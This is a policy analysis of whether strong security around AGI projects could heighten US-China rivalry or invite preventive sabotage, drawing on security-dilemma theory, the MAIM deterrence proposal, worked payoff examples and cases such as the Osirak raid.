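John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and none ever feels secure enough to stop. Herz saw the atomic stand-off of his day as an extreme case of this cycle. The cycle can occur even if nobody is aggressive, so a government can't escape it just by having good intentions.

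Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that states have fewer ways than individuals to protect themselves without threatening others. People can put bars on their windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without giving anyone but criminals a reason to object. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Even if a British statesman sincerely told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, the ships would be just as dangerous to Japan.

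Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell from a rival's weapons if the rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself. These two factors combine to give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises turn into wars | A milder dilemma: states can often find security policies that are compatible |
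| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can show what they are by what they build | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage and acted on that belief. Jervis thinks the technology of the time actually favoured defence. Had leaders understood that, they could have secured their borders with fortifications and waited out a crisis. A rival government's beliefs about AGI may likewise matter more than what AGI can really do.

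A state's response also depends on how much harm it would suffer from misjudging its rival. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that expects cheating to destroy it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans argued about this when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its opponents thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union took the lead, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A government that expects AI to improve gradually is in the opponents' position, but one that expects the first AGI to settle the balance of power permanently will think like the supporters.

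### A locked data centre and what it holds

SL5's guards, metal shielding and isolated network can't attack anyone. Jervis counts strengthening missile silos as purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike any easier. By that comparison, SL5 is nearly harmless to rival states.

But Jervis also warns about a state so secure that its safety "provides a base from which it can exploit others". He classes bomb shelters and missile defences for cities as mainly offensive, even though they save lives, because a state whose cities are safe from retaliation can threaten its enemies more freely. If a rival believes that AGI could disarm it, heavy security around an AGI project will look more like a city defence than a missile silo.

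Chinese strategists have particular reason to be alarmed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on studies of Chinese writing about deterrence. That writing emphasises "asymmetric strategic stability", in which nuclear powers remain vulnerable to one another even if their forces are unequal. If a rival had an AI system that could find or disable China's missiles, China would still be vulnerable but the rival would not.

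It is an open question whether AI favours attack over defence. Katzke and Futerman examine the case for racing to superintelligence by accepting its assumptions and working out what follows. One assumption is that AI would advance to superintelligence so quickly that the first state to have it could overwhelm the others, including their nuclear deterrents. If so, attack has the advantage. If AI instead spreads gradually through national economies, as electricity did, a state that is somewhat behind can keep up militarily.

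It is also hard to tell attack from defence. The same general model might help design a medicine or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and Katzke and Futerman consider the civilian and military uses of such models nearly indistinguishable. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to recognise, because it would need the largest data centres and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

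Rival states can recognise a project without knowing what it is for. A project meant to gain a long lead so that its developers could be careful would have the same fenced-off data centre as one meant to dominate the world. SL5 would also remove some reassuring evidence, because an isolated model can't serve the public and its civilian uses would be harder to see. So a government that believes AGI will be decisive will probably see the doubly dangerous case, while one that expects gradual progress will see the milder dilemma.

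### How protection could lead to rivalry

A rival state may infer from a project's security that the project is valuable. Military-grade security is expensive and slows research, so a company is more likely to accept it when it has something important to guard. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company is close to AGI. It also thinks a company would have an 80% chance of installing such security if it were close, and a 20% chance if it weren't. If the government learns that the company has installed it, the government should raise its estimate to 50%.

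The signal would be much weaker if Washington required the same security at every leading company. Rivals then couldn't tell from the guards which company was close, though they could tell from the rule how seriously Washington took the technology. The signal also adds little when companies publish detailed test results, because a rival can read those instead.

Protection can also hide how far a project has got. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could conceal a superintelligence project altogether, since energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities would all reveal it. These clues show the size of the effort better than its results, so a rival might know that the United States was spending enormous sums on AGI but not whether the money had achieved anything. The rival's planners have more to fear from underestimating an enemy than from overestimating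 one, so they are likely to lean towards assuming the worst, as Americans did in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s.

*Racing to the Precipice* argues for secrecy with a model in which hidden capabilities reduce the average risk. But the teams in that model know the true range of capabilities their rivals might have. A frightened government may plan as if its rival were at the top of the range, which would weaken the argument.

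Rivals may also imitate what they see. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) suggest that if the West merged its AGI efforts, China might do the same in response. The Western lead would then stay the same, or shrink if China merged its efforts faster and more efficiently.

If China copied only the security, that could be good. A Chinese company that guards its weights well gives criminals and terrorists one less place to steal from. But two closed projects would know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh's result about slow detection would apply to both projects, because neither could easily show the other that it had stopped.

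Finally, the arguments people use to win support for security can also lead to rivalry. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how a political issue becomes a security issue, a process they call securitisation. Someone with authority declares that the issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience believes this claim, whether or not the danger is real. The audience will then accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that it would normally reject.

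Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that over about two years the leading AI companies moved from describing AI as a benefit to all humanity to describing it as a contest with China that only one side can win. One of her examples is a newspaper article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which "we" seems to mean both Altman and the United States. She thinks such language is the only reliable way to get both American parties to spend public money on AI.

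Altman was writing for American policymakers, but Chinese officials can read him too. Werner reasons that if Chinese leaders believe whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently dominated, they should either catch up by any available means or stop whoever is ahead. The harder China tries to catch up, the more justified American officials will feel in having treated it as a threat.

A project can improve its security without alarming rival states. Werner herself considers protecting model weights the most important factor in keeping the American lead. But advocates of military-grade security need a very good reason for such costly measures, and national survival is the most persuasive one. They could justify many of the same measures by pointing to criminals, industrial spies or AI agents that attack outside systems. Those arguments would worry foreign governments much less.

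Once officials see an issue as a contest for survival, they may stop considering restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concludes that Britain should build one, and never mentions the option of neither country building.

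### Breaking in for reassurance

A government that can't see inside a rival's project may try to break in and look. Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two nations that don't trust each other will often find it prudent to penetrate each other's networks, even if neither wants to harm the other, according to the Belfer Center's page on the book.

Vice's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes how the NSA broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using and obtained their source code and new tools. This information helped the United States defend its own networks. The operation was defensive, but it still involved breaking into another country's computers. In a passage that Defense One (2017) quotes, Buchanan says that such intrusions threaten other states, "often unintentionally", and can lead to escalation.

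A state that discovers an intruder in its network can't easily tell the intruder's aim. ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a scholarly discussion of Buchanan's book, notes that the software states use for spying also works for attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* predicts that leaders will judge an intrusion by how much they trust the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how dangerous they consider intrusions in general. By these standards, a Chinese break-in at an American AGI project would probably look like the start of an attack, or at least theft, even if the spies only wanted to know how close the project was to AGI.

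Military-grade security would stop many break-ins by rival states, but it would also stop a rival from learning that a project was years away from success. That news might slow a race more than diplomacy could. Without it, the rival would have a stronger motive to break in. It would also need more powerful tools, which would look more threatening if the project's guards found them.

Jervis describes a similar difficulty with submarines. To learn whether its own missile submarines are safe, a state may have to study how to hunt submarines, and that research threatens the other side's submarines. A government that wants to know whether its AI projects are secure might similarly practise breaking into someone else's.

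### When secrecy keeps the peace

Some research suggests that secrecy can make rivals less likely to fight. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (Carson 2015) argues that it helps adversaries keep a war limited. Carson's best-known case is the Korean War. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of Carson's later book *Secret Wars*, recounts that American intelligence agencies knew by early 1952 that Soviet pilots were flying daily combat missions over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war. Both the Soviet Union and the United States kept this secret for about half a century.

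Carson argues that both governments kept quiet to avoid a larger war. If the American public had known that Soviet pilots were shooting at Americans, it might have demanded retaliation. Silence left American leaders free to do nothing. They could also infer that the Soviets were probably not trying to provoke anyone, since they were hiding their involvement. Carson found similar behaviour in the Spanish Civil War, where Nazi Germany adjusted its covert help to one side to avoid strengthening the hawks in Britain and France.

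On this theory, rival leaders can ignore a government that quietly helps an AI company with security, but they can't ignore a president who announces a national effort to build superintelligence before anyone else. This is a good argument against publicity, and it fits the earlier distinction between guarding a project and declaring a national one.

The Korean War case is a weaker argument for hiding what an AI project can do. American leaders knew about the Soviet pilots and chose to keep quiet, so their calm did not come from ignorance. The secrecy also helped to limit the fighting, as both sides wanted. Keeping quiet about AI projects does not limit them in this way, because both states can still build as fast as they like.

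Such discretion may also be harder to maintain today. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators now expose much covert activity. The largest data centres are among the easiest things to find from above. Winter-Levy also thinks Carson may be too optimistic about how well states learn from experience.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, ask when a state should reveal a secret military capability that would stop working once an enemy understood it. Secrecy protects such a capability but prevents it from deterring anyone. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines very well, and it kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would find a countermeasure. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who found one, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability.

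They advise hiding a capability that is unique and easy to counter. A state can more readily reveal one it could replace, especially if the enemy would be slow to respond. In 1983, for example, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of Soviet air-defence communications to show that the Soviets were lying about it. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. In a later study, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states do tend to reveal capabilities under these conditions.

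A state can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets know the technology was effective and fed them false details about it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, advises states to publicize their capabilities but keep the technical data secret.

AI companies can do the same with test results. By Green and Long's criteria, a government could let a company publish general results, since several companies have models of similar ability. The government would have more reason to hide a specific flaw that a model had found in a rival state's software, because the rival could fix the flaw once it knew.

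Green and Long mainly discuss impressing an adversary, though, and a state in a security dilemma may need to reassure its rival instead. Publishing excellent results could deter a rival or make it race harder. Revealing capabilities is most likely to calm a rival that has overestimated them. If a project is more advanced than its rivals expect, revealing its capabilities would give them more reason to fear it.

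### What writers on AI expect

Hadshar and Davidson's note contains the most detailed discussion of whether security provokes attacks on AI projects. They expect a single Western project to be harder to steal from than several, because it would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money, and access to the American government's best protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew very large, its extra staff and buildings could give thieves more ways in than several smaller projects would.

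They can't tell whether a single project's better protection would outweigh the stronger motive to steal from it, but they think the answer depends on who is trying to steal the weights. Better protection would keep out many groups with modest resources, while China has both the skill and the motive to try much harder. So a single project would probably do more to stop weights from spreading to criminals and minor states than to stop China from getting them.

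Hadshar and Davidson also expect that merging the projects would intensify the race with China, and that a project founded to beat China would find it politically difficult to slow down when safety required it. They describe their conclusions as very uncertain. But they attribute the provocation to merging the projects, and they see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies separately.

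If China doesn't already know how valuable AGI is, seeing the American government put everything into one project could persuade it. China would then try harder to steal a model that it had not previously thought worth a major operation. But if China already knows, it is fair to object that a thief wants a model for what it can do, whoever owns it. Two equally capable models would then be equally tempting, so the better-guarded one would be safer. A merged project would attract more attacks only because its models were better.

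On this view, security provokes a rival less than a government's commitment to build AGI does. Applying the same security to several private companies would give China much less evidence of a national effort than merging their projects would. China might also react less strongly to a merger if the United States did it to make AI safe and China believed that was the reason.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks rivals will race as hard as they can whether or not the United States protects its AI projects. If he is right, the United States loses little by protecting them, because its rivals would not have held back otherwise. But better security could still change how rivals race. If it stopped China from stealing American models, China might put more effort into its own research or into sabotage. Kokotajlo would also have to explain why a state such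 as China would race as hard as it could before it was convinced that AGI was near.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with the idea that a race is inevitable. They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, which is the same as the coordination game in the RAND model: each state will hold back if it trusts the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last two numbers in the opposite of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

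Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. If it holds back too, its expected payoff is 10*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because even a little trust is enough when a race would be so much worse than restraint.

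That conclusion depends on the payoffs assumed. If a state got 8 for racing alone and 4 when both raced, it would need to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman assign racing low payoffs because they expect it to bring a high risk of war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of liberal democracy even in the country that wins. Someone who thinks these dangers are small would choose different payoffs.

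Another of their examples shows more directly how secrecy could start a race. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. It would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%. A hidden Chinese project, or one that American officials merely suspected, could push that estimate over 10%.

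Security also makes it harder to gather the evidence that trust depends on. Katzke and Futerman draw on the arms-control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors have to learn enough to be sure that a state is keeping an agreement, but if they learn too much, they may weaken its defences, and states often prefer an arms race to that risk.

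Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about monitoring AI because a superintelligence project would need data centres that satellites can see. Satellite monitoring would help enforce a ban on such projects. It would be less useful for an agreement that let both countries train AI within limits, because inspectors would have to find out what was happening inside the data centres. What they saw there could reveal the project's methods.

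Katzke and Futerman's most direct challenge to military-grade security is that it may leave a rival with only bad options. China can keep up with a poorly secured American project by stealing from it. If security prevents the theft and China believes that the project will give the United States decisive power, China may use force instead. Katzke and Futerman see few ways for a superintelligence project to avoid both theft and attack. The rival would have to be unaware of the stakes, be fooled about the project's progress, or believe that it could win the race itself.

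Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that the first superintelligence would be decisive and that states know it. A rival that is less sure of this can do its own research, negotiate or wait when its spies fail. The argument is therefore most convincing at the very end of a race, when the leader is obviously close and the rival has no time left to catch up.

### What governments have reacted to

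No AI company is known to have SL5, so nobody has seen how a rival would react to it. Some other things have provoked a response since 2022.

American controls on chip exports have clearly alarmed China. Werner reports that China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use to make advanced chips. It also stepped up work on its own chip-making tools, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. This was the third round of such state investment in ten years, so China would probably have spent some of the money anyway.

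China's reaction to chip controls is a poor guide to how it would respond to better security. Chip controls stop China from buying something it needs, whereas guarding model weights only stops it from stealing them. China can complain openly about chip controls, but it would be awkward for it to complain about protection against theft.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman take this as evidence that the idea was gaining influence in Washington, although a month later they found that it had not yet significantly changed American military or industrial policy. The call did not make any AI company more secure, so if it alarmed Chinese leaders, they were reacting to a publicly stated American ambition to build AGI first.

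The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI for scientific research, followed in November 2025. It is a better example of government commitment than the commission's proposal because the government launched it. But a Chinese response to it could be as much about competition in science as about AGI, and would be very weak evidence about the effect of guards and isolated networks.

Reported Chinese limits on travel by AI staff are a closer test of whether protection itself alarms rivals. They serve the same purpose as the travel rules in the SL5 draft, since people who stay at home have fewer chances to give away what they know. If such measures alarm rivals, we would expect these limits to have worried American officials. But the American arguments for racing described so far are about Chinese theft and Chinese progress in AI, and none depends on China keeping its researchers at home.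 This is modest evidence that states care more about what a rival might build than about how it guards its staff.

The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, despite years of chip controls and the commission's call for a race nearly two years earlier. But at the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at SL3 or below, and each side could still learn a good deal about the other's AI from public products and published research. The two governments might find it harder to trust each other if both kept their best models on isolated networks.

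The White House's Super Intelligence Force began work in October 2026. Its name suggests a race, as did its head's remarks on the alleged bugging of OpenAI. If China responds to the force, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it is reacting to the government's commitment, the talk of a race or the prospect of tighter security.

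## Could a well-protected project invite a preventive attack?

Katzke and Futerman warn that China may use force against an American AI project once China can no longer steal from it. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects the target to be stronger or harder to hit later. In the best-known theory about such attacks on AI projects, the threat of attack keeps the peace.

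### Peace through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower would have caused its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

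A state that builds superintelligence may dominate all the others if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, for instance by getting a hacker or a blackmailed employee to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. Because each great power can do this to the others, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should make one.

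Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already more or less in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states build data centres far from cities, agree on which projects count as threatening, and allow inspections. The paper says it does not advocate attacks.

MAIM depends on every project staying vulnerable to sabotage. If a state protected its project so well that nobody could sabotage it, rivals could no longer use that threat to deter the state from trying for superintelligence. Rivals who saw this coming might want to attack before the protection was finished.

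Hendrycks and colleagues draw part of this conclusion. They suggest that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. They also write that information security strong enough to keep out a superpower would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". They would have companies defend themselves against terrorists and insiders, but not against the most capable states. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, about the level reported for OpenAI and Anthropic.

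This advice conflicts with the case for preventing theft. If Chinese hackers can get into a network to spoil a training run, they can probably copy the weights too. Someone who relies on MAIM therefore has to accept the thefts that Aschenbrenner fears. That is easier to accept if MAIM does stop everyone from bidding for dominance.

Sabotage doesn't always require the same access as theft, though. SL5's isolated network and cap on outgoing data make it hard to copy a model, but they don't stop a missile or an attack on a nearby power station. An SL5 project in an ordinary building would still be exposed to force, and a rival who wanted to stop it would have lost most of the covert ways to do so, leaving mainly violent ones.

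Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, prefers a different nuclear analogy. He presents it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Brundage points out that the United States and China might occasionally like to break into each other's nuclear command systems, but that on the whole each would prefer the other's to be secure. He thinks they may feel the same about AI, and that the real choice may be between working together towards high security and both remaining insecure.

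Security around an AGI project could resemble either nuclear command systems or a missile defence, depending on what the project is for. Nuclear command systems make rivals safer when they work, by preventing accidents and unauthorised launches, while a missile defence lets its owner threaten others more freely.

### When striking now beats waiting

Protection is most likely to tempt a rival when the rival can see it coming. An example with made-up numbers shows why.

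Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30% chance that a project will become dangerous, in which case the rival will lose 100 units. It can sabotage the project now or wait for proof of the danger. Sabotage would work 60% of the time now and 50% of the time later. An attack also causes the rival a loss of *C* from retaliation, the risk of a wider war and the anger of other countries.

If the rival strikes now, it incurs *C* for certain. It also suffers the loss if the project was going to be dangerous and the sabotage fails, which adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 100, or 12, for an expected total of 12 + *C*. If the rival waits, it incurs *C* only in the 30% of cases where the project proves dangerous, and half of those attacks fail, so the expected total is 0.3 × (*C* + 50), or 15 + 0.3*C*. Striking now is therefore better for the rival only if *C* is less than about 4.3.

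Suppose the project is about to install protection that will cut the success rate of a later attack to 10%. A late attack would then save the rival only 10 on average, so the rival wouldn't attack late if doing so cost more than 10. In that case, waiting would mean an expected loss of 30. Striking now would still mean an expected loss of 12 + *C*, which is better than waiting if *C* is less than 18. The prospect of protection therefore makes the rival willing to accept about four times the cost to attack early.

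If the protection is already in place, sabotage works 10% of the time whether the rival tries it now or later. The rival's expected loss is 27 + *C* if it strikes now, where *C* is what it loses by attacking. If it waits, its expected loss is 27 + 0.3*C*, or 30 if *C* is too high to justify an attack even with proof. Waiting is therefore better whatever the size of *C*.

| State of the project | Success now | Success later | Striking now beats waiting if it costs less than |
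| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightly protected, no change coming | 60% | 50% | 4.3 |
| Protection on the way | 60% | 10% | 18 |
| Protection already in place | 10% | 10% | Never |

So the danger lies mainly in the transition. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about burying a data centre, which would take years and give a rival time to sabotage the site during construction.

A project can reduce this danger by starting to install protection early, when its rivals still think it has little chance of becoming dangerous. If the rival in the example put that chance at 5%, it would strike during the transition only if an attack cost less than about 2.6. Starting late also carries the risk that a sudden rush to install guards suggests to rivals that the project is dangerous. In the earlier example about what rivals infer from security, seeing the security raised a government's estimate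 from 20% to 50%. With protection on the way, that change would raise the cost below which it would attack from 12 to 30.

The "never" in the table assumes that the rival has only one chance to strike. If it can strike now and try again once it has proof, the three limits become about 11, 18 and 2.8. Their order stays the same, but cheap attacks make sense even against a well-protected project. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection, argues that for defences in general, a tiny chance of success is no reason to hold back if an attack costs almost nothing. Mueller adds that some ways of attacking AI would be very cheap.

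The example also assumes that proof arrives in time. If a project hides what its systems can do, its rival may never get proof, in which case waiting for it means never acting. Suppose the lightly protected project in the first row starts hiding its capabilities. The rival now compares 12 + *C* with 30, so the limit rises from 4.3 to 18, as it did when protection was on the way. On these numbers, hiding capabilities tempts a rival to strike just as much, but doesn't make the strike more likely to fail.

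### Can rivals see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold, who wants state secrecy for the riskiest models, also criticizes MAIM. He argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM depends on nations observing one another's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A rival could miss a project that is about to succeed, which would make its threat of sabotage useless, or it could mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and might then start an unnecessary war.

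Others share Arnold's doubt. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, though MIRI accepts the premise that states won't remain passive.

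In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps says AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because outsiders can count missiles, while progress in AI is in data, private code and computing clusters. She thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, since states that can't tell what a rival is doing assume the worst. Brundage is more hopeful about monitoring hardware, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large clusters use a lot of energy. But he concedes that a country can hide who controls a cluster, and that outsiders can't tell from the chips' location what they are being used for or how good the methods are.

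Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable nations would threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat. They believe the right stabilising measures can turn this readiness to sabotage into deterrence.

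A frightened state can attack without proof, which makes Arnold's objection more worrying, because the project it attacks may be harmless. Deterrence also requires the project's owner to know what would provoke an attack and to believe that staying within the limits will prevent one. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help with this, but they would face the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

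Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise them. That is a good argument about today's companies, but it would be much weaker for an SL5 project that served no customers and used its best models only for its own research. Such a project would therefore pose two problems for MAIM, because rivals would find it harder to sabotage the project and harder to tell whether they needed to.

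### Would a rival dare?

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says MAIM works only if each power believes that another takes superintelligence seriously, that the other will try to stop it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that states will be so sure about something so speculative. He also notes that preventive strikes have been rare even when they made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

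*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, likewise argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

How much a rival expects to lose matters as much as how confident it is. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist and the collection's most sceptical contributor, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-organised nuclear force in one blow, since the defender can move its launchers at random, use decoys and keep its missiles off any network. Nobody could test such an attack in advance either. A government that agreed with Fearon would expect to keep its nuclear deterrent whoever built AGI first, so it would have much less reason to attack.

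Mueller replies, in effect, that a government could attack because it believes its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is a fantasy. He compares this with Japan's desperate decision to go to war in 1941. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he admits that companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to do so.

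He also doubts that China is necessarily looking for a way to stop American projects. It might prefer to follow quickly, letting the Americans reach AGI first and then using the technology better. That plan would depend on spying, and an attack would ruin it. Security that kept spies out would therefore damage China's best peaceful option, which revives Katzke and Futerman's worry.

Nuclear weapons and large armed forces probably do a lot to discourage an open attack on either country's data centres. But Mueller thinks there must be some level below which a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Milder punishments are still possible, but a state that expects to remain undetected is hard to deter with any threat. In the worked example, a covert attack might have a *C* of 2, and the rival would make it whether or not protection was on the way. The rival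 would make an attack with a *C* of 10 only if it expected the project to become much harder to hit. The prospect of strong security therefore makes the most difference to attacks with a middling *C*, since the rival would make those with a low *C* anyway and would rule out those with a very high *C*.

The country leading the race could also be the attacker. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A country that had just built AGI might sabotage the runner-up to keep its monopoly. In that case, good security at the runner-up's project would discourage the attack, particularly if it was in place before the leader built AGI.

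### What if there are copies elsewhere?

Even a successful strike may achieve little. The same RAND critic of MAIM says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz adds that companies back up their work, so sabotage might delay a project by a few months at most, and he isn't sure what that delay would accomplish. MIRI also doubts that sabotage can prevent progress.

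A delay helps a rival more in a close race. A rival that is two months behind could use three months of disruption to take the lead, while one that is a year behind would still be nine months behind. In the example, suppose the project can rebuild, so that a successful strike prevents only half the loss. The limit when protection is on the way then falls from 18 to 9. Backups make a strike less useful and therefore less tempting, even if they don't make it less likely to hit.

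Military-grade security can make an AI project easier to destroy. The best protection from theft is to keep a model's weights in as few places as possible and train it in a handful of closely guarded buildings, but this leaves an attacker with missiles fewer buildings to hit. A project that kept several encrypted backups and could move its work to other data centres would survive an attack better, though spies would have more places to look. If an attack destroys the only data centre large enough to train or run the model at scale, the project may be unable to use its backups for a year or more.

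In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on resilience rather than on winning or slowing the race. They recommend measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. In his contribution to the collection, Mueller says that resilience usually poses little threat to others. He thinks the same is true of most protection for an AI industry, because it provides far less offensive power than ordinary weapons do. But he accepts that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

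Mueller thinks the US government would struggle to reassure rivals by making the country's AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, duplicated in many places and privately owned. Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement not to fortify data centres. If Mueller is right, such an agreement would leave American AI less exposed than MAIM requires. It would leave a single national project more exposed than today's industry, because the project would have fewer sites.

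### A reactor in Iraq and a bomb in China

No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to stop it from reaching AGI. The closest evidence comes from governments that considered attacking another country's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor just outside Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. The Israeli government said it attacked when it did partly because the reactor was not yet running. Bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Israel said it could not have attacked then.

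This closely resembles the transition in the example, except that the consequences of an attack were about to change, rather than its chance of success. Israel had one large target in a known place, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, was in no position to start another war. The site's air defences did not deter the Israelis, who lost no aircraft.

The attack succeeded, but it also led Iraq to make its programme harder to attack again. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at several hidden sites, and inspectors discovered how large the effort was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq's progress towards a weapon had been hesitant before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to set up a secret and much more determined programme. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq wanted a bomb all along and that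 Israel closed off the plutonium route.

The United States decided differently about China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China a grave danger, and his officials discussed sabotage, air strikes and joint action with the Soviet Union. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that even a successful one would probably delay China by only a few years. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb.

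American intelligence about the programme was poor. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China tested one that used enriched uranium, and officials could not be confident that they had found every important site. This uncertainty gave the programme some protection, because nobody could promise that bombing the known sites would stop it. The case fits the bottom row of the table fairly well, since China was already difficult to disarm and the Americans therefore gained little by hurrying.

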